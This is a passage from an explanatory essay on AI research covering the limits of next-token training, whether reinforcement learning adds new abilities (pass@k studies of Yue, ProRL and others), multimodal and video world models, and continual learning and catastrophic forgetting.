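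State tracking is the exception, because a hybrid with sign changes removes a limit that one-pass transformers probably have. To most users this too will look like an efficiency gain, since a transformer can get around the limit by writing out the steps. It matters more when the model has to track something through a long input before it can write anything.

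## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

A new architecture won't fix a weakness caused by the training objective. Some researchers think next-token prediction teaches a model to continue text but not to plan. If so, models need a different objective, and laboratories already use one in reinforcement learning (RL). Researchers still disagree about whether RL gives a model abilities it didn't get from pretraining.

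### A shortcut that hides the plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, looked for a task that next-token training fails to teach at all. They did not rely on the common criticism that small errors add up over a long answer, because a model that rarely makes mistakes has still learned to predict tokens well, so software could catch its mistakes and backtrack.

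In their task, several paths lead out from a central point like the arms of a star. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, the centre and a goal at the tip of one arm, and must write the route from the centre to the goal. If the arms are 7–12–31–5 and 7–40–9–22, and the goal is 22, the answer is 7, 40, 9, 22. During training, the model is given the correct earlier tokens whenever it predicts the next one. To predict the 9, it only has to find the connection that starts at 40, and it can predict the 22 from the 9 in the same way. Only the step from 7 to 40 requires looking ahead. Once the model has learned to follow single connections, predicting the later tokens no longer helps it learn that step.

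Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent network, on 200,000 such graphs until they got every training example right. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose the first step at random, so they were right about a fifth of the time on graphs with five arms. Both designs failed, so the training objective is a better explanation for the failure than the architecture.

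However, even models trained from scratch could solve the task when the researchers reversed the answers, because only one connection leads back from the goal. Next-token training can therefore teach the method if the steps appear in a suitable order. A model could also write the route backwards in its chain of thought before answering. Human text rarely includes such notes, but RL might teach a model to write them.

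### Predicting several tokens at once

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the correct earlier tokens, so that the model had to predict the whole route from the graph. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't even fit the training data.

The approach did better on the open-ended tasks in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). In one task, a model learns from examples that each list two children and then their shared parent, and has to produce new ones. This resembles inventing a pun, where the writer needs the punchline before choosing the words that lead up to it. A next-token model can predict the parent from the two children already listed, so it doesn't learn to choose the parent first. Instead, it has to learn which children are siblings, and with 100 parents of 50 children each, there are 245,000 ordered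 pairs of siblings but only 5,000 parent–child links.

The researchers measured what share of a model's outputs were valid, new and not repeats of one another. Adding multi-token prediction raised a 2-billion-parameter model's score nearly fivefold on this task and a similar one, mainly because the model copied less of its training data. In news summarisation, the method made the larger models' summaries only slightly more varied, and not in every test. Nagarajan and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink with more training data, so their result is more about how efficiently models learn from data than about what they can learn.

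Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta tested the idea on larger models in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024). A 13-billion-parameter model trained to predict the next four tokens at each position solved 12% more problems on one programming benchmark and 17% more on another than a comparable next-token model. But the method made small models worse. DeepSeek-V3, released later that year, used a version that predicts one extra token. Multi-token prediction is a useful addition to ordinary training, but planning a story or a proof requires thinking much further ahead than four tokens.

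### How training on checkable answers works

In RL with checkable answers, the model writes several answers to the same problem, perhaps eight. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The software then subtracts the group's average from each reward:

A_i = r_i − average(r)

If two of the eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so A_i is +0.75 for the correct answers and −0.25 for the wrong ones. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. The updated model then writes new answers. Many versions also divide A_i by the spread of the rewards.

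This removes the shortcut in the star task, because the model now predicts each token from its own earlier tokens only. If it takes the wrong first step, it ends at the wrong tip and gets no reward. But if all eight answers are wrong, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### Why one try and 256 tries give different answers

Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts, to find out what RL has changed. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table shows an invented example with two problems.

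| | One attempt: before → after RL | 256 attempts: before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 2% → 60% | 99% → 100% |
| Problem B | 0.5% → 0.01% | 72% → 3% |
| Average | 1.25% → 30% | 86% → 51% |

A user who asks each question only once would find the trained model far better. But it has almost lost the ability to solve problem B, and it can't solve any problem that the base model couldn't solve with enough attempts.

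Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. After 450 training steps, pass@1 on these problems had risen from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 had fallen from 67.2% to 64.3%, a loss of about 58 problems. They saw similar crossovers in models with up to 32 billion parameters, and on programming problems and questions about images. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, one base model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

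Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what RL can achieve. Even if they are right, RL could still improve a lot before reaching that limit. In their comparison of six RL methods, the trained models' pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

A model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so the team checked the hardest AIME problems by hand. They found at least one valid solution for five of the six clear cases. But one of the two base-model solutions printed as correct has two mistakes that cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The team may therefore have judged the solutions too generously. Lucky guesses can't explain the programming results, though, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

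The conclusion also depends on what counts as an existing ability. A language model gives every token some probability, so in a trivial sense the base model can already produce every possible solution. By that standard, training AlphaZero only brought out moves that its untrained network could have made by chance. If RL raises the chance of a solution from one in a million to one in two, most people would call that a new ability. Yue's results only cover solutions that the base model finds within a few hundred attempts.

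Later results are mixed even in mathematics. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that on the AIME a 7-billion-parameter base model eventually caught up with its RL-trained version, but a 32-billion-parameter one never did. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a crossover for Qwen3-14B, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 figures would fit 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the fall may be a single problem.

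### Tasks where the base model doesn't catch up

The best-known opposing result is *ProRL* (2025), in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider mix of reasoning tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the run at about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. Liu's team reported that the trained model solved some tasks where the base model failed at every k they tried. The gains were largest where the base model was weak, which may be why Yue's team saw none in mathematics and code, where Qwen models are already strong.

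The clearest newer figures come from *AuXSpec* (2026), which used reinforcement learning (RL) to train a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal descriptions of what a program should do. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the RL-trained model solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. Of the roughly 300 problems, 33 were solved only by the trained model and one only by the starting model. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, but the starting model solved fewer problems with 256 attempts than the trained model did with eight.

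Studies of agents, which act over many turns, also suggest that reinforcement learning adds abilities. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested three RL methods on several base models and reports that the trained models stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew. In *KARL* (2026), a search agent's best result from two attempts beat its base model's best from sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model would not catch up, since Yue's base models often needed tens or hundreds.

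### How a model gets its first success

RL that learns only from success needs a way to start on a task that the base model always fails. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested this on the task of finding a route through a star-shaped graph with ten arms. Four training methods, including two designed to reward progress along the way, stayed at zero success when the base model never found the route. All four solved the task when the base model started with a success rate of about 20%. Mixing easier graphs into the training data also got the model past zero.

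Partial credit can work too. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model failed on every attempt. Rewarding only programs that passed every test taught it nothing. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first and then stalled. Starting with partial credit and then switching to the strict reward raised the success rate by nearly 100 percentage points. The base model must therefore have sometimes written programs that passed some of the tests.

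*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) proposes predicting such results by estimating how many groups of attempts will contain a success that uses the new behaviour. If one attempt in 1,000 is such a success, only about 0.8% of groups of eight will contain one, but that is still about 80 groups out of 10,000. If the rate is one in a billion, almost certainly none of the 10,000 groups will. The paper tested this in a small artificial world and hasn't yet confirmed it with RL on a real pretrained model, but it would explain how Yue's and Liu's teams could both be right.

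### New combinations of old skills

A model can also do something new by combining things it already knows. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used RL to train it on problems that applied two of them in a row. The model learned to handle pairs it hadn't practised, as well as longer chains. Next-token training on the same problems didn't produce this ability. Because the operations were invented, the model couldn't have learned the combinations from its pretraining text.

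Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, joined existing problems into longer ones, because a model learns nothing from problems it always gets right. RL on the joined problems improved reasoning in models of 4 to 30 billion parameters more than RL on the original problems did. The joined problems may have helped simply by being harder, so this is weaker evidence that the models learned to combine skills.

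Yuan's experiment is good evidence that RL can teach a model to combine skills. It is less certain whether RL can also teach the basic skills, as *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes in its review of the dispute. But much of mathematics and programming consists of combining known steps, so learning new combinations could greatly improve a model's performance in both.

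### The ceiling and the cost

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how RL improves with compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R on mathematics problems that they had kept out of training:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the starting pass rate, C is the RL compute, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of R_0 = 0.21, A = 0.61, B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate is 0.41 after 2,000 hours, 0.53 after 8,000 and 0.59 after 32,000, so the second fourfold increase in compute raises the pass rate about half as much as the first.

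The curve predicted real runs well. When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's training, it closely matched the results up to 100,000. But its ceiling applies only to one model, training method and set of problems. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one test, and longer answers and larger batches also raised it. A larger model beat the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. So a run that levels off may have reached the limit of its settings rather than a limit of RL.

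Toby Ord objects that RL uses compute inefficiently. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) compares two ways of improving OpenAI's o1 model, using OpenAI's own charts. Letting the model write 100 times as much reasoning raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, Ord estimates, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take about 10,000 times as much compute, and a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much. RL learns slowly because a right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, even if the answer is 10,000 tokens long.

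Ord thinks RL looked cheap because laboratories started with so little of it. Increasing RL tenfold adds only about 9% to the total cost of training if RL starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if the two start out equal. He expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before the cheap gains ran out.

Ord's figures are rough because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and most of the evidence came from one mathematics contest. He also assumed that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's prediction loss has fallen faster since February 2026. That matters because RL seems to work better on a stronger base model. Models have kept improving since he wrote, but laboratories don't publish enough to show how much of the gain came from RL, so his warning about relying on RL alone still applies.

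### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to base models before they had finished pretraining. On school mathematics problems, this raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the researchers first trained the same unfinished models on worked solutions, RL improved only pass@1. Whether RL does more than help a model select among answers it can already produce may therefore depend on what the model learned just before RL.

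*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) applies RL to ordinary text, without an answer checker. The model writes a short thought before it predicts the next token. Its reward is the amount by which the thought increases the log probability of the token that follows in the text. If a thought raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is ln(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39. When the last phase of pretraining used this method, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks rose by 19%.

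### What this means for the objective

If Yue's finding held for all tasks and much longer training, pretraining would determine what a model can do, and the critics would have good reason to look for a better way to pretrain. But Yue's team also found that a 7-billion-parameter model could get past its base model's limit by training on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This is ordinary next-token training on better examples, so in that case neither the network nor the next-token objective was the obstacle.

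Newer results suggest that reinforcement learning can add abilities on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds. If so, a flaw caused by next-token training needn't remain in the finished model, and progress would depend more on finding the first successes and on rewards that measure the right thing.

Even in mathematics, a program that compares only final answers would give full marks to the AIME solution with two cancelling mistakes. A proof checker would reject it, but most work has no equivalent check. 机器之心 reports Tworek as saying that feedback in real life often comes late and that some tasks have no single right answer. People also learn mathematics partly by reading definitions and thinking them over, without outside reward. Comparing several attempts is also often impractical. A model can try a programming problem eight times in a few minutes, but a company can't launch the same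 product eight times under the same conditions to see which plan works best.

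## Whether images, video and robot data teach what text does not

Reinforcement learning can add to what a model learned in pretraining, but pretraining still uses mostly text. People who want to add images, video and robot recordings make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that other data can replace text when text runs out. The second is that a model trained only on text lacks something it could learn by watching the world. For example, video might teach a robot to pour water without making up for a shortage of text.

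### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the supply of text. It estimates that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each, which is about 440 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. The full calculation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, gives 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

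Much of this text is of poor quality. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that, after removing duplicates, developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without making their models much worse. They also assumed that training on good text several times could be worth as much as having up to five times more text. Epoch AI's summary, also called *Will we run out of data?*, puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens after both adjustments, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. No newer estimate seems to have replaced it.

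The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and their size had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion tokens in about four years, which fits the team's median date of 2028 for using up the stock (range 2026 to 2032). If the shortage has already begun, it hasn't slowed the fall in OpenAI's published loss, which has been faster since February 2026.

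Villalobos and colleagues also estimated that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens of text and its video to 1,350 trillion. Adding both to the indexed text would make the raw stock about four times as large. If training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, that would delay the shortage by less than two years, even if a token of video were as useful as a token of text.

### A child's 16,000 hours

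LeCun often uses a short calculation to argue that vision is the richer source. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and if each fibre carries one byte a second, the brain receives 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

At four bytes per token, 10^14 bytes of text is 25 trillion tokens, the size of a large training set. A person would need several hundred thousand years to read that much. LeCun concludes that a small child has already taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text.

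The multiplication is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumed rate. In early 2024, LeCun used ten bytes per fibre, which made the total ten times larger. Bytes are also a poor unit for comparing kinds of data. Villalobos and colleagues chose to count tokens partly because compression can change a dataset's storage size by orders of magnitude.

Counting tokens gives a very different answer. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on video at one frame per second, with 256 tokens per frame. At that rate, 16,000 hours of video is about 15 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 25 trillion in the text. At 30 frames per second it would be about 440 billion, still under 2%. This count understates how much video contains, because a visual token is a long list of numbers and holds more detail than a word. But video can be repetitive, and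 a child who looks at the same wall for a minute doesn't learn 60 times as much as in the first second.

LeCun replies that a system needs redundancy to learn, because it can't predict anything in pure noise. He is right about that, and it is another reason not to measure learning in bytes. A child who watched a screen of random dots for years would learn nothing, even though no program could compress the data it produced.

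The amount of visual data children take in probably does not explain why they learn so well, either. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) notes that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, although sight seems to speed up the process. They do so without most of LeCun's 10^14 bytes. Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, but it can do far less than the child. Children also choose where to look, pick things up and ask questions, which may matter more than how long they watch.

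### Training on text and pictures together

If pictures teach something that also helps with text, a model trained on both should predict text better than one trained on the same text alone.

For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), Shukor, Fini and colleagues trained 457 models that take in text and images but predict only text. Their loss, averaged over captions, illustrated documents and plain text, fell in proportion to C^(-0.049), where C is training compute. The published exponent for GPT-3, which trained on text alone, is -0.048. In both cases, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by roughly 11%. Adding images therefore doesn't seem to slow the gains from scale. But GPT-3 trained on different text, so the comparison doesn't show whether the images made the models better at language.

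Another test by Shukor's team suggests that models are slow to learn from pictures what text teaches. The team compared models trained from scratch on the mixture with models that started from a network already trained on over 2 trillion tokens of text. The models trained from scratch caught up on captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens of mixed data, but they might need as many as a trillion to catch up on plain text and illustrated documents.

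Tong's team, which included LeCun, trained text-only models to compare directly with models trained on both text and images. The mixed models learned to predict the next token in text and to remove noise from images. The team measured perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on real text, so lower is better. At 10^21 training operations, a standard network scored 13.3 with images and 13.6 without. In a mixture of experts, where each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks, the score was slightly worse with images, at 12.3 against 12.0. Each difference amounts to about 0.02 in the loss, so adding images neither helped nor harmed text prediction much.

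The type of visual data made some difference. In one experiment, every model trained on 520 billion tokens of text, and the mixed models also trained on 520 billion tokens of other data. Video without words slightly improved predictions of ordinary web text, while photographs with captions gave the worst results of any mixture. On a second collection of text, less like the training text, all the mixed models did slightly worse than the text-only one. Tong and colleagues blame the captions, whose wording differs from that of most web text, more than the pictures.

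This is evidence against the idea that video can replace text. The model with video trained on twice as many tokens as the text-only model but was barely better at predicting text. Adding up to 100 billion tokens of image data to various fixed amounts of text also hardly changed the perplexity. If images could replace missing text, perplexity should have fallen roughly as it does when a model gets more text.

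Text was much more useful for image tasks. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently made the models better at generating images. The team also trained models to answer questions about images, using either 100 billion tokens of practice questions or 20 billion tokens of them plus 80 billion tokens of other data. The mix worked better, whether the other data was video, captioned photographs or plain text.

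Processing video also takes a lot of compute that developers could have spent on text, even if they have all the video they want. Tong's team estimated that with 100 times the compute, a standard network should train on about 18 times as much visual data but only about 11 times as much text. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the best ratio of visual data to text would be 14 times as high as for a model with 1 billion. The mixture of experts narrowed the gap between visual data and text but didn't remove it.

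### As few words as a child hears

Images might matter more when a model has little text to learn from. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, limits entrants to 100 million words of training data, which is more than children hear by the age of 13. In 2024 the organisers added a multimodal track and supplied 2.9 million images paired with half of the words. Teams could add any number of other images. Their models also had to take the language-only tests, so that the organisers could see whether images helped a model learn language from fewer words.

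None of the entries in that track beat the organisers' baseline models. A later entry, *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025), improved on earlier baselines, but its multimodal models did worse than text-only ones on tests of grammar. Mixing in the weights of a text-only model reduced this gap. The organisers merged the multimodal track into the text tracks for the 2026 competition, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) again gives the failure to beat the baselines as a reason.

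These results are stronger evidence against training on captioned photographs than against learning from visual experience. In the data the organisers supplied, 50 million words of captions replaced conversation, stories and film subtitles, which probably teach more grammar. A child also learns the word "cup" while reaching for one or watching someone drink, whereas a captioned photograph leaves out the action and what happens next.

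### What text already contains

Images may add so little because text already describes much of what they show. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in similar ways, because the same world produced all the data.

Huh's team tested whether vision networks and language models share structure, using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. They gave the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language model, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network's internal numbers. If both networks place a beach close to a harbour and far from a kitchen, they share some structure. Better language models agreed more with the vision networks, even though they had learned only from text. But even the best pair shared only about 16% of neighbours on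 average, or fewer than two of the ten, compared with about 1% by chance. Huh's team left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a real difference, so pictures may still teach much that text does not.

In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), Junlin Han and colleagues tested which kinds of text prepare a language model to work with images. In more than 100 controlled experiments, they trained models on different mixtures of text before teaching them to use images. The ability to reason about images came mainly from text such as code, mathematics and academic writing, and it kept improving with more such text. Descriptions of the visible world also mattered, but adding more of them soon stopped helping. Recognising what is in an image depended more on the vision network and the image training.

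On this evidence, a model needs images to learn to see, but it learns much of how to reason about them from text. This fits Tong's finding that plain text improved answers to questions about pictures, though the studies share several authors and so aren't independent. These results weigh against the view that language models can't reason about a scene because they learned from words. But most questions about still images don't require a model to predict what a falling object will do.

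### Video as a substitute for robot data

The best evidence that video teaches what text does not comes from robots. According to the abstract of the V-JEPA 2 paper (2025), quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, Meta first trained the model on internet video with no record of anyone's actions. It then used less than 62 hours of robot video to teach the model how a robot arm's actions change a scene. Given a picture of the goal, the model could plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in two labs, though it had no data from either lab and no training on those tasks.

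Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% for picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. That is impressive after so little robot data, but the system is still too unreliable for most jobs. People also had to supply pictures of intermediate stages, such as the arm holding the object, so the system didn't plan the whole task itself.

Tong's team measured how much general video helps with a similar task, predicting what a moving robot's camera will see after a turn or a step. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of general video planned routes better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data. With the total fixed at 200 billion tokens, raising the share of navigation data above about 1% hardly helped. The model could also follow commands in ordinary English, such as "get out of the shadow!", although its navigation data described movements as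 numbers.

These experiments therefore show that video can replace scarce robot data, but not that it can replace text. This supports LeCun's plan for models to learn how the world works mostly from recordings, with a small amount of action data added. Plain text also improved navigation in Tong's tests, though less than video did.

### Tests of intuitive physics

Psychologists test what babies know about objects by showing them impossible events, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and checking whether they look longer. Researchers can test a video model in much the same way, by showing it a possible clip and an impossible one and measuring how far its predictions are from what happens in each. The model passes if its error is larger on the impossible clip, so guessing would succeed half the time.

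In early 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, was right 98% of the time on IntPhys, a test of this kind. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that could take in video, did little better than chance. These results seemed to strongly support predicting summaries.

Later that year, Florian Bordes, Garrido and colleagues released IntPhys 2, which has more complex and realistic scenes. It tests whether a model expects objects to continue to exist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and not pass through one another. Most models scored close to 50%, while people were almost always right. The earlier success on simple scenes therefore didn't show a general grasp of these principles. These models are well over a year old, so we can infer little from their scores about the best current systems.

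### Cases and laws

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simple animations of shapes that moved and collided according to known physical laws. The generators' predictions were almost perfect for new clips that resembled the training clips, but badly wrong when objects had speeds or sizes outside the training range. Neither bigger models nor more clips of the same kind solved the problem.

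The mistakes suggested that the generators were copying the most similar training example. After training on red balls and blue squares, a generator given a blue ball turned it into a blue square. When the team set one feature against another, colour mattered most, followed by size, speed and shape, even though colour plays no part in the laws of motion. This resembles the mistake that Marcus's network made after training only on even numbers.

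However, more varied training data helped the models handle new combinations of familiar objects and events. When the team increased the number of scene types from 6 to 60, the share of physically abnormal videos fell from 67% to 10%. A model trained on millions of hours of real video may have seen situations close to most everyday ones, which could be enough for a household robot. Such a model would be less useful to an engineer who wants to predict how an unfamiliar machine will behave. Kang's models were also small and trained only on animations, so larger video models might still learn physical laws.

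Newer world models have not settled this question. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2 on 11 November 2026, according to the United Arab Emirates' state news agency (WAM, 2026). PAN 2 takes a starting scene and a written description of an action, and generates a video of what might happen next. Like a JEPA, it predicts changes in an internal summary of the scene, but it then turns the result back into video so that people can compare its predictions with what really happens.

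WAM reports "advanced results" in areas such as cause and effect and object persistence, but gives no scores. The PAN team has written its own benchmark for such models, *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), which tests whether they can follow multi-step instructions and simulate alternative outcomes. Independent results would be more convincing, and the university has made them possible by releasing PAN 2's weights and code.

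Eric Xing, the university's president, argues that text isn't enough to teach practical skills, just as nobody learns to swim from theory alone. Watching videos of swimmers isn't enough either, so his comparison supports practice, which Silver and Sutton recommend, more than it supports training on video.

### Reasoning outside the physical world

No controlled study seems to have shown that training on video makes a model better at mathematics, law or programming. When Meta connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, the combined system scored 84.0 on the PerceptionTest benchmark, but the questions were about videos. Tong's team measured text prediction, images and navigation, and did not report tests of written reasoning. World Labs says Atlas improves with more training compute, but its published demonstrations concern images, video and 3D scenes. The clearest evidence of transfer to reasoning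 is that training on code and mathematics helps models answer questions about pictures.

This is weak evidence that video can't help. Tong's standard models used 1.5 billion parameters per token, which may be too few to reveal a benefit for difficult reasoning. Average perplexity could also hide an improvement. Suppose 1% of the tokens in web text depend on knowing how objects behave, and video lowers the loss on those tokens by one point. The average loss would fall by only 0.01, less than the differences Tong's team found between models with and without images.

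A more sensitive test would use written questions about physical situations, such as what happens to a full glass on a tray when someone tilts the tray. If training on video raised scores on these questions but left scores in algebra and contract law unchanged, the video would be teaching physics that text had failed to teach. Scores in algebra and law would also have to rise to support LeCun's larger claim that a model of the physical world is a foundation for general intelligence.

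## Whether a deployed model can keep learning

A language model's weights stay as its developer released them, whereas a new employee spends months learning the boss's preferences and the firm's odd procedures. Many critics now rank this limit first, including Tworek, who wants a network that decides for itself what to remember, and Sutton, who thinks the world is too big for any fixed model to capture.

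In "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel describes spending perhaps a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rates them 5 out of 10. They may start out better than an average person at many tasks, but he couldn't get them to improve as his human editors had. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing the next student written instructions.

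### Whether long inputs and notes are enough

Patel concedes that models learn within a session. When he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions were better. An obvious way to extend this learning is to make sessions longer and save notes between them. Amodei leans toward this approach, saying that trained models learn quickly from material in a long input.

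Patel objects that summaries lose too much. When he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it often undid an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. Longer inputs would postpone this problem, but a worker who reads and hears 50,000 words a day takes in about 6 million words, or roughly 8 million tokens, in six months. Even a million tokens is a long input for a current model. Most of those words don't matter later, so good notes might still be enough for many office jobs. Notes would help less with skills that people can't put into words.

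Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied on the same page that a little fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would probably fix Patel's podcast tasks, and that no company had made this easy. He thinks people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. He sees models as worse at judging their own work and learning less from each attempt, but considers these differences of degree. He also thought in 2025 that something other than learning on the job limited models on most useful tasks. That argument has become weaker, because models now complete much longer tasks but still start each job without having learned from earlier ones.

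### Four places to store a lesson

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of learning at work, defines continual learning broadly enough to cover both sides:

(new weights, new notes) = U(weights, notes, experience)

U is the procedure that turns experience into lasting changes. The notes include anything the software around the model keeps, such as saved instructions. An agent with frozen weights can still learn under this definition.

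| Method | What it stores | How much | For how long | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | A key and a value for each token, in every attention layer | Up to the model's input limit | Until the session ends | Memory, and more work for each new token |
| External notes | Text in files | Almost unlimited | Until someone deletes it | Finding the right note and reading it again |
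| Fine-tuning | Changes to the model's weights | Limited by the size of the network | Until later training overwrites it | Examples, a training run and the risk of forgetting |
| Self-updating layers | Changes to a small part of the network | Fixed | Usually until the input ends | Extra calculation while reading |

Suppose an editor tells an AI assistant that its opening clips are too long. With in-context learning, the complaint stays in the input, and the model draws on it through attention when picking the next clip. Merrill's team gave a figure of 128 MiB of memory per layer for 32,000 tokens. At that rate, a model with 32 such layers would need about 120 GiB for a million tokens.

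An assistant can keep external notes. When an editor complains that an opening clip is too long, the assistant writes "keep opening clips under 20 seconds" in a file, and the software pastes this into later sessions. A million words of notes take up only about 6 megabytes. But the assistant has to identify the complaint as worth recording, and the note may omit the editor's reason for it.

A developer can fine-tune the model by turning the complaint into training examples and adjusting the weights. A separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so developers often freeze the network and train a small set of extra weights for each customer. A self-updating layer changes its own weights as the model processes the complaint, without a separate training run.

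### Catastrophic forgetting

Fine-tuning is risky because new lessons can overwrite old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a tiny model predicts how many days late a parcel will be:

delay = a × snow + b × strike

Snow and strike are each 1 or 0. The model first trains on days with both, when parcels are two days late. Starting from zero, gradient descent settles on a weight of a = 1 for snow and b = 1 for strike. The model then trains only on days with snow and no strike, when parcels arrive on time. This lowers a to 0 and leaves b at 1, so the model now predicts a delay of one day when there is both snow and a strike, although the correct answer is still two.

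The weights a = 0 and b = 2 would fit both lessons, so a lack of capacity didn't cause the forgetting. Training on a mixture of old and new examples, known as replay, would have found these weights. According to *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), replay is often impractical for language models because the old data may be unavailable. Penalising changes to the weights takes extra storage and computation, and adding new components to the network often works only for a particular task.

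### Fine-tuning that forgets less

A more recent approach has the model practise on its own answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The student sees only a question. The teacher also sees an expert's answer to it. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The basic loss is the average, over the student's answers, of

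log [P(answer | question) / P(answer | question, expert's answer)]

If the student gives an answer a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the term is ln 4, or about 1.39, and training makes the answer less likely. (In practice, a version that reverses the comparison worked best.)

The method should cause less forgetting because the teacher expresses the lesson much as the model itself would, so the weights need to change less. On a task of choosing the right software tool, ordinary fine-tuning moved the model's outputs 1.26 units from the original outputs, by a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, while the teacher's outputs were 0.68 units away.

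Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model in turn on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped once training on the next began, but with self-distillation the model kept all three. Their main test model was Qwen-2.5-7B, which is small by current standards.

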